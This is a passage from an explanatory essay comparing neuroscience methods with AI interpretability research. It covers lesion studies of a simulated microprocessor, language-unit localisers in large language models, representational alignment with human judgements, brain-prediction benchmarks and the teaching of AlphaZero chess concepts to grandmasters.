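The other methods produced equally tidy results. A few transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they plotted did not directly set that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence one another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in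 Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals matter to how the chip works, but finding them does not reveal the cycle of reading, decoding and executing instructions.

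The study shows that standard methods can give orderly results that explain little, even with complete, noise-free data, but it doesn't show that they fail on every system. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and expect lesions to be more informative if the chip can repeat a single operation. The chip is also a harsh test for lesions in particular. The games differ in their programs, which are stored in memory, so no transistor could be specialised for Donkey Kong. A trained network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so some of its parts could be specialised.

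### Starting from the task

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object that ten seconds of a game without a player is hardly behaviour. They add that recording a whole game would not have helped either, because Jonas and Kording were not testing any hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how objects move in the game, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip makes this happen.

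Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how barn owls locate sounds. A sound from the left might reach the left ear 100 microseconds before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together. If the left ear's path to one cell takes 100 microseconds longer, that cell responds to this sound. A row of cells with different delays therefore turns a time difference into a position. Researchers later found much of this arrangement in barn owls, but gerbils solve the same problem in another way. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone could have reached Jeffress's explanation from recordings alone.

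*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that the microprocessor study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do what. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

Starting from a theory has its own risk with AI models, because a model may solve a task in a way nobody expects. For example, a researcher who assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers the way schools teach would have looked for a step that carries the 1, which the model does not use.

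*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to networks. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it follows, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. When Haiku adds two numbers, for example, the computation is addition, the algorithm combines an estimate with a last digit, and particular internal features and connections perform each step. Keller and Eisenmann point out that developers know a language model's hardware, its matrix multiplications and its training objective, but cannot predict many of its abilities from them. Developers are missing the second level, the algorithm that training produced.

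According to Vilas and colleagues, many interpretability researchers stop once they find a part of a model that affects an output. In one case, researchers located layers that carry facts in a GPT model, but changing those layers did not reliably change the facts as expected. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain regions were involved in speech, but they understood what each region did much better after theorists proposed the steps of the computation.

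Some researchers hope to avoid misleading theories by describing a network's smallest parts first and working upwards. Vilas and colleagues reply that this approach also involves assumptions, since someone has to choose which parts, inputs and behaviours to examine. When these assumptions are left unstated, they are harder to test than a stated theory.

### Removing several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the microprocessor study with better lesions. They evolved a small network that played Space Invaders with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random play. When they removed neurons one at a time, losing neuron 0 made little difference. Yet cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Presumably the neuron then kept sending the wrong signals, which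 disrupted the network more than removing the neuron did.

They then removed many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, treating the neurons as features and the game score as the model's output. Neuron 0 now ranked first. Single lesions can miss a part's contribution when another part can replace it, just as deleting one of two documents that state the same deadline leaves a language model's answer unchanged.

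A Shapley value measures how much a neuron contributes, but not what it does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the connections to find that out, and they traced the most important contributions to two neurons that inhibited themselves and each other.

### From information to mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare how the two fields have gone wrong and separate the questions that an explanation of a network has to answer. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease from age and blood pressure, as in the suppressor example. An investigation could ask:

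1. Is the information present? A probe can read the patient's age from the activations.
2. Does the model use it? Researchers shift the activations in the direction that represents greater age, and the estimated risk changes.
3. What role does it play? If the model treats age as a risk in itself, the shift should raise the estimate. If it uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, the shift should lower the estimate, because a high reading is less unusual in an older patient.
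4. How do the parts fit together? If the correction works through an internal feature for "abnormally high blood pressure", holding that feature constant should cancel the effect of age.

Both fields have evidence that a system can contain information without using it. In human vision, decoders can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A probe's accuracy in reading a property also may not reflect how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

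Even when we know that a system uses a part, it is difficult to identify that part's role, because the rest of the system reacts to an intervention. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but permanently destroying the same region disrupts it only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that normally receive the region's signals. The immediate disruption therefore exaggerates how much singing depends on the region.

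A similar problem arises in language models with attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. When researchers remove some heads, later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. This "self-repair" can make a head look less important than it normally is, which is the opposite of the error with the finches. The compensation also happens while the network processes a single input, so it doesn't involve relearning.

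An experiment on mice shows how to get from roles to organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. One hemisphere might maintain this activity by itself, each might hold a separate copy, or the two might depend on each other. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either hemisphere can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have established. Hu and colleagues recommend similar series of interventions for networks, but give no equally clear example of a network studied this way.

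They also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, which bears on the debate about whether neurons are the right unit to study. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. In artificial neural networks, a neuron's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance, although some selective neurons do affect the output. One way to choose a unit is to look for what stays the same across models. Some circuits follow much the same algorithm throughout training and at different model sizes, even though the components that carry it out change.

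These principles show which conclusion a result supports, but not how much evidence is enough. Hu and colleagues have not tested whether following the principles helps researchers produce better explanations.

### What full access changes

A network removes several obstacles that brain researchers face, but not all of them.

| Obstacle in brain research | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Recordings cover few cells and contain noise | Disappears: researchers can record every activation |
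| A brain never returns to exactly the same state | Disappears: the same run can be repeated with and without a change |
| Lesions affect nearby tissue and may be permanent | Disappears: researchers can change one unit and restore it |
| Nobody has a full record of what the animal has learned from | Mostly disappears for developers, who can search the training data |
| The system may not use information that a decoder can read | Remains, but is easier to test |
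| Other parts may compensate for a lesion | Remains |
| Results depend on the chosen tasks and stimuli | Remains |
| Several explanations may fit the same evidence | Remains |

The simulated microprocessor offered the three advantages in the top rows, but the methods still failed to explain it. Full access therefore helps mainly because researchers can run thousands of interventions designed to distinguish two explanations, where a neuroscientist might manage a few.

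Even unlimited experiments may not identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation and found several circuits and algorithms that met the same criteria. Activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another, can also give different results depending on how researchers choose the second input and measure the effect.

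Neuroscience benefits too. In Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Grace Lindsay and David Bau argue that artificial neural networks provide a much-needed test of neuroscience's tools. Lindsay has since proposed merging the fields, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably gain the most.

Researchers already use interpretability methods on models of brain data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) studied a network that reconstructs speech from electrodes in one person's brain. The network works better when the person speaks aloud than when they only imagine speaking. Replacing its activations for imagined speech with those for spoken speech improved the reconstruction, and the reverse replacement severely damaged it. These results explain where the network's performance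 comes from, but they don't establish how the brain produces speech.

### Finding a language network in a language model

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a short task that compares two conditions. The person reads sentences and strings of invented words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same procedure on 18 language models:

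1. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve invented words.
2. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 of them.
3. They gave each unit a t-value, which is the difference between its average responses divided by the uncertainty in that difference. A unit that averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.0 for invented words, with an uncertainty of 0.1, has a t-value of 10.
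4. They selected the units with the highest t-values. The top 1% of the Llama model is about 1,311 units.

They then ablated these units in ten of the models. Removing just 0.125% of the units lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Without its top 1% of units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it completed the sentence normally when a random 1% was removed. Like the brain's language network, the selected units were most active for sentences and least active for jumbled invented words, and they responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations and computer code.

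Localisers for other abilities worked less consistently. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for reasoning about other people's minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. They looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. They found evidence of specialised units for reasoning about other people's minds in four of ten models and for demanding reasoning in three. They used one benchmark for each ability, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters.

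These experiments combine tuning with ablation, so they show that the language units respond to language and are necessary for it, but not what those units compute. Ablating the units also cannot show that the model's language ability is separate from its other abilities. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails at everything because it cannot understand any question in words.

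Other studies have looked for more specific units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified neurons in Llama 3 associated with different parts of speech. Ablating them changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% after ablating random neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found overlapping units for several kinds of grammatical agreement, such as between subject and verb ("the dogs bark") and between determiner and noun ("these dogs"). This suggests that the grammatical category of agreement also exists within the models.

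However, random units are a lenient comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (2025) tested localisers for mathematics and for reasoning about other people's minds on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It also ablated the units that were least active during the task, which sometimes did more damage than ablating the selected units. Ablating the units selected for mathematics also often harmed reasoning about other people's minds more than ablating the units selected for that reasoning. A unit may therefore respond to a task, and impair it when removed, without being specialised for it.

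## Whether human-like models are easier to explain

A bolder step than borrowing neuroscience's methods is to claim that a model becomes easier to explain as it becomes more like a person. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) states this as a hypothesis about models "more closely aligned with human understanding". Testing it requires a definition of "human-like", and the word can mean at least three things:

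- Behaving as people do: the model gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes.
- Grouping things as people do: the model treats the same things as similar. The degree to which it does so is its representational alignment with people.
- Resembling brain activity: researchers can predict the brain's responses from the model's activations.

A model can have one of these qualities without the others. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to name objects that places lizards close to some plants and fruits because their pictures have similar textures, colours or backgrounds. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that a 2023 network that labels photographs better than people do was no better at predicting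 activity in monkeys' visual cortex than a network from 2019. A model that matches brain activity well may also still represent objects differently from people. Neuroscientists often use the image network VGG-16 because its activations correspond well to brain activity, but it relies more than people do on how objects look.

### Comparing two sets of similarities

Representational similarity analysis compares how people and a network relate items to one another, because nobody can directly compare a person's idea of a dog with the network's activations for one. Researchers measure how different each pair of items is for people, using ratings or choices, and for the model, using its activations. They then correlate the two sets of differences.

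| Pair | Dissimilarity for people | Rank | Dissimilarity for the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Wolf and car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two sets of numbers may be on different scales, so researchers often correlate the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The differences are −1, 0 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

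This model's correlation of 0.5 suggests moderate agreement, even though the model treats a wolf as more like a car than like a dog. A second model with dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 would also score 0.5, although it groups the dog with the wolf, as people do. Real studies use far more pairs (1,854 objects make about 1.7 million), which makes the score less sensitive to chance. But the score doesn't show which pairs cause the disagreement, or whether the model puts dogs near wolves because both are animals or because both stand on grass.

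### Same choices, different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined what such a score reflects. They used 4.7 million answers from people who had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. They simulated 20 million answers from VGG-16 by pairing the two pictures with the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one out. From each set of answers they derived dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that predicted the choices, with 68 for people and 70 for the network.

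Mahner and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.55 between the object similarities of people and those of VGG-16. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture of the two. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Suppose the task is to pick the odd one out from pictures of a lettuce, a cucumber and a hammer. A person picks the hammer because the others are food, and a network might pick it because the others are green. If a loaf of bread replaces the cucumber and a green bottle replaces the hammer, the person picks the bottle and the network picks the bread.

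The network's "animal" dimension was low for some animals and high for some cages and mesh, but only the direct comparison with people showed this. Standard explanation methods did not reveal it, because Grad-CAM heatmaps and images generated to score highly on a dimension fitted the names people had given the network's dimensions. A partial resemblance to human concepts can therefore make an explanation more misleading, because a user who reads "animal" will assume that the dimension matches the human concept.

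### Training a model on human judgements

Larger models do not automatically group things more as people do. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on its alignment with human judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The 2024 paper therefore changed the training:

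1. The researchers took a large image network and learned a linear transformation of its activations that reproduced people's odd-one-out answers, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of answers on new questions. Because people disagree with one another, the most that any model could be expected to match was about 67%.
2. They used the teacher to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, into clusters. They then made new questions from two pictures in one cluster and one from another.
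3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

They tested the results on a new set of questions called Levels, which 473 people had answered. The table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as most people, which guessing would do 33% of the time.

| Question | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
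|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At a category's boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks could match the majority's answer more often than people matched each other, because any one person often disagrees with the majority. The networks also became more uncertain about questions that people took longer to answer. On broad categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which a network had to learn each category from a single example.

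Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this work leads towards more interpretable systems, but their experiments measured similarity judgements and accuracy, not whether anyone understood the networks better. They also doubt that perfect alignment with human judgement is always desirable, since that judgement has flaws and may vary between cultures.

### Predicting brain activity

Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks models by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. For a neural test, researchers show images to an animal and record its neurons, then run the same images through a network. They use some of the images to fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activations in one layer. They then use the formula to predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings. A neuron's response to the same image varies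 from one viewing to the next, so they divide the correlation by the highest value that this noise allows. If the correlation is 0.4 and the limit is 0.8, the adjusted score is 0.5.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) averages each model's scores for four visual areas and for behaviour into a single number that can be used to rank models. A model that matches behaviour well but the brain poorly can then get the same average as one that matches both moderately well.

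For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better. Linsley and colleagues found that this stopped at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Beyond that point, the best predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

One possible reason is that the newer networks rely on different parts of the image than people do. Linsley and colleagues asked people to highlight the regions that helped them recognise an object and compared these with maps made from the networks' gradients. As networks became more accurate, agreement first rose, then dropped sharply as they began to use cues such as backgrounds and watermarks. The weaknesses of gradient maps also affect this comparison, but training networks to make their maps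 match the human ones improved their predictions of brain activity, which supports this explanation.

A larger study found a plateau instead of a decline. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. In its simplest form, their curve for the brain score S is

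S = E − A · X^(−α)

where X is the amount of training, E is the level at which the score flattens out, and A and α are fitted constants. Suppose E is 0.6 and each tenfold increase in training halves the remaining gap. A network that scores 0.4 would then rise to 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575. The two studies are compatible, since one compared networks by their accuracy and the other by the scale of their training. Neither suggests that ordinary progress in AI will keep making vision models more brain-like.

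Gokce and colleagues raised the scores moderately by training networks on brain recordings as well as images, but the largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the formula that connects activations to neurons. A score can therefore rise substantially without any change in the network, so it partly measures the formula. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that high scores may not be enough to show that a model is similar to a brain, and calls for stricter criteria, including causal tests.

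### A direct test with people

None of these studies tested whether more human-like networks are easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did, for six image networks. It used sparse autoencoders to find the networks' internal features. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activated it, nine photographs in which it was highly active, and heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

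| Network | Trained on | Click score (chance = 50) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Photographs with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled photographs | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Photographs with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled photographs | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features they located worst. Feeling that one understands was again a poor guide to understanding.

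Colin and colleagues then tested which properties of the networks correlated with the click scores. Accuracy at recognising objects did not correlate with them. Agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, had a correlation of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on Levels, though the second result was not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as between two butterflies, had correlations of −0.41 and 0.20. Relying on the same image regions as people had a correlation of only 0.14, so training a network to use those regions may not make its features any clearer. The best predictor, at 0.91, was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, which is not a form of human-likeness but gives people something definite to point at.

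These results give the hypothesis some support, but only for one kind of alignment. With only six networks, a single unusual one can change the correlation a great deal, and a third property could produce both human-like groupings and clear features. How to measure alignment is also unsettled. Before any extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues had ranked DINOv2 first and a ViT-B trained on labels last on the broad questions in Levels. The correlation of 0.71 requires something closer to the reverse order, since people located ViT-B's features best and DINOv2's worst. The two groups may have used different versions of the networks or measured similarity differently.

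A stronger test would compare people's interpretations of the features in a network and in a copy trained on human similarity judgements. This would still measure how well people understand internal features, not whether they can predict the network's outputs or catch its errors. The study also did not examine whether resemblance to brain activity makes a network easier to understand.

### Explanation as a bridge to the brain

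*XAI2Brain* connects all three kinds of resemblance in a cycle. Brain-inspired networks yield interpretable models, explanations of these models improve our understanding of the brain, and that understanding guides the design of AI that is more adaptive and reasons more like humans.

The claim that brain-inspired models are more interpretable has the least support. Nobody fully understands the brain, so a network that copied it perfectly would be just as hard to explain. Serre and Pavlick (2025) warn in *From Prediction to Understanding* that neuroscience could replace one black box with another of comparable complexity. Resemblance should help people most when the model resembles something they already understand, such as their own everyday categories. This is consistent with the result on broad similarities.

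One objection to drawing conclusions about brains from models is that a model can predict well without explaining. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets accurately from a false account of how they move. Serre and Pavlick describe networks that were trained on simulated orbits and predicted them well but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws. Centaur, a language model trained on the choices people made in hundreds of psychology experiments, predicts new participants' choices better than classical theories do, and the training also made its activations correspond more closely to human brain activity. Yet in some cases it predicts accurately without being given the task, by using patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which cannot be how people decide.

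(Serre also co-wrote the papers by Linsley and by Colin, so these criticisms come partly from the same laboratory.)

A weaker version of this step avoids the objection. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the brain, which researchers must then test with independent evidence. For example, adding a certain direction to a language model's activations can turn "good" into its opposite, "bad", and the same direction works in other contexts. Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for similar regularities in recordings of human brain activity. Maghsoudi and Mishra blended their speech network's activations for imagined, mimed and spoken words and found that the three lie on a continuum inside the network. Researchers could test whether the same continuum exists in the brain, which the network result alone doesn't establish.

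Evidence for the last step, using knowledge of the brain to build better AI, is mixed. In the study by Gokce and colleagues, a network with a brain-inspired design reached high brain scores after very little training, but more conventional networks could overtake it with enough data. Training on human judgements did improve accuracy, but those judgements are behavioural data, which can be collected without any knowledge of the brain.

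*XAI2Brain* limits the resemblance between networks and brains to function and information, which is sensible but weakens the case for using explanations of one to explain the other. Two systems can perform the same function by different steps, as the two programs that sum the numbers from 1 to n do, so if the resemblance is only functional, finding out how a network recognises a face doesn't reveal how a brain does it. *XAI2Brain* also calls for "mechanistically grounded" alignment, which would require evidence that the steps correspond. A functional resemblance is enough for more modest purposes, such as predicting brain signals for a prosthesis or describing a model's output in familiar categories.

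### Concepts that people do not have

If models were explainable only to the extent that they resembled people, nobody could learn anything from their differences. Chess is a good test of this because programs have played better than any person for decades. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations.

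Human concepts may be a poor guide to the layers closest to a network's decisions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. The researchers could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones.

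Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. Such positions should involve knowledge that the program acquired late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with inferior ones it had considered. They searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the chosen line had higher activations at every step. If the activations are (3, 1) for the chosen line and (1, 1) for a rejected one, v = (1, 0) gives 3 against 1.
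3. They found other positions that fitted each direction and used them to train an early, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if this "student" then played better in new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

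About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Many of the rest were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the low number does not mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or written explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

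| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters raised their score from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough that White could give up its queen several moves later and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

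Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's play may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The researchers had checked for such a general effect in the AI student by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters.

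Even with these doubts, the study is evidence that people can learn from a model that does not already share their concepts. It also suggests a drawback of making models more human-like, since training AlphaZero to group positions as people do might have erased the ideas that interested the grandmasters.

The explanation method was human-centric, because chess players often learn from themed puzzles, but it depended on exceptional students. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, and the grandmasters needed considerable time for each puzzle. If a lender's model relied on such a concept, a refused applicant could not be expected to learn it from examples, and no short sentence would convey it accurately.
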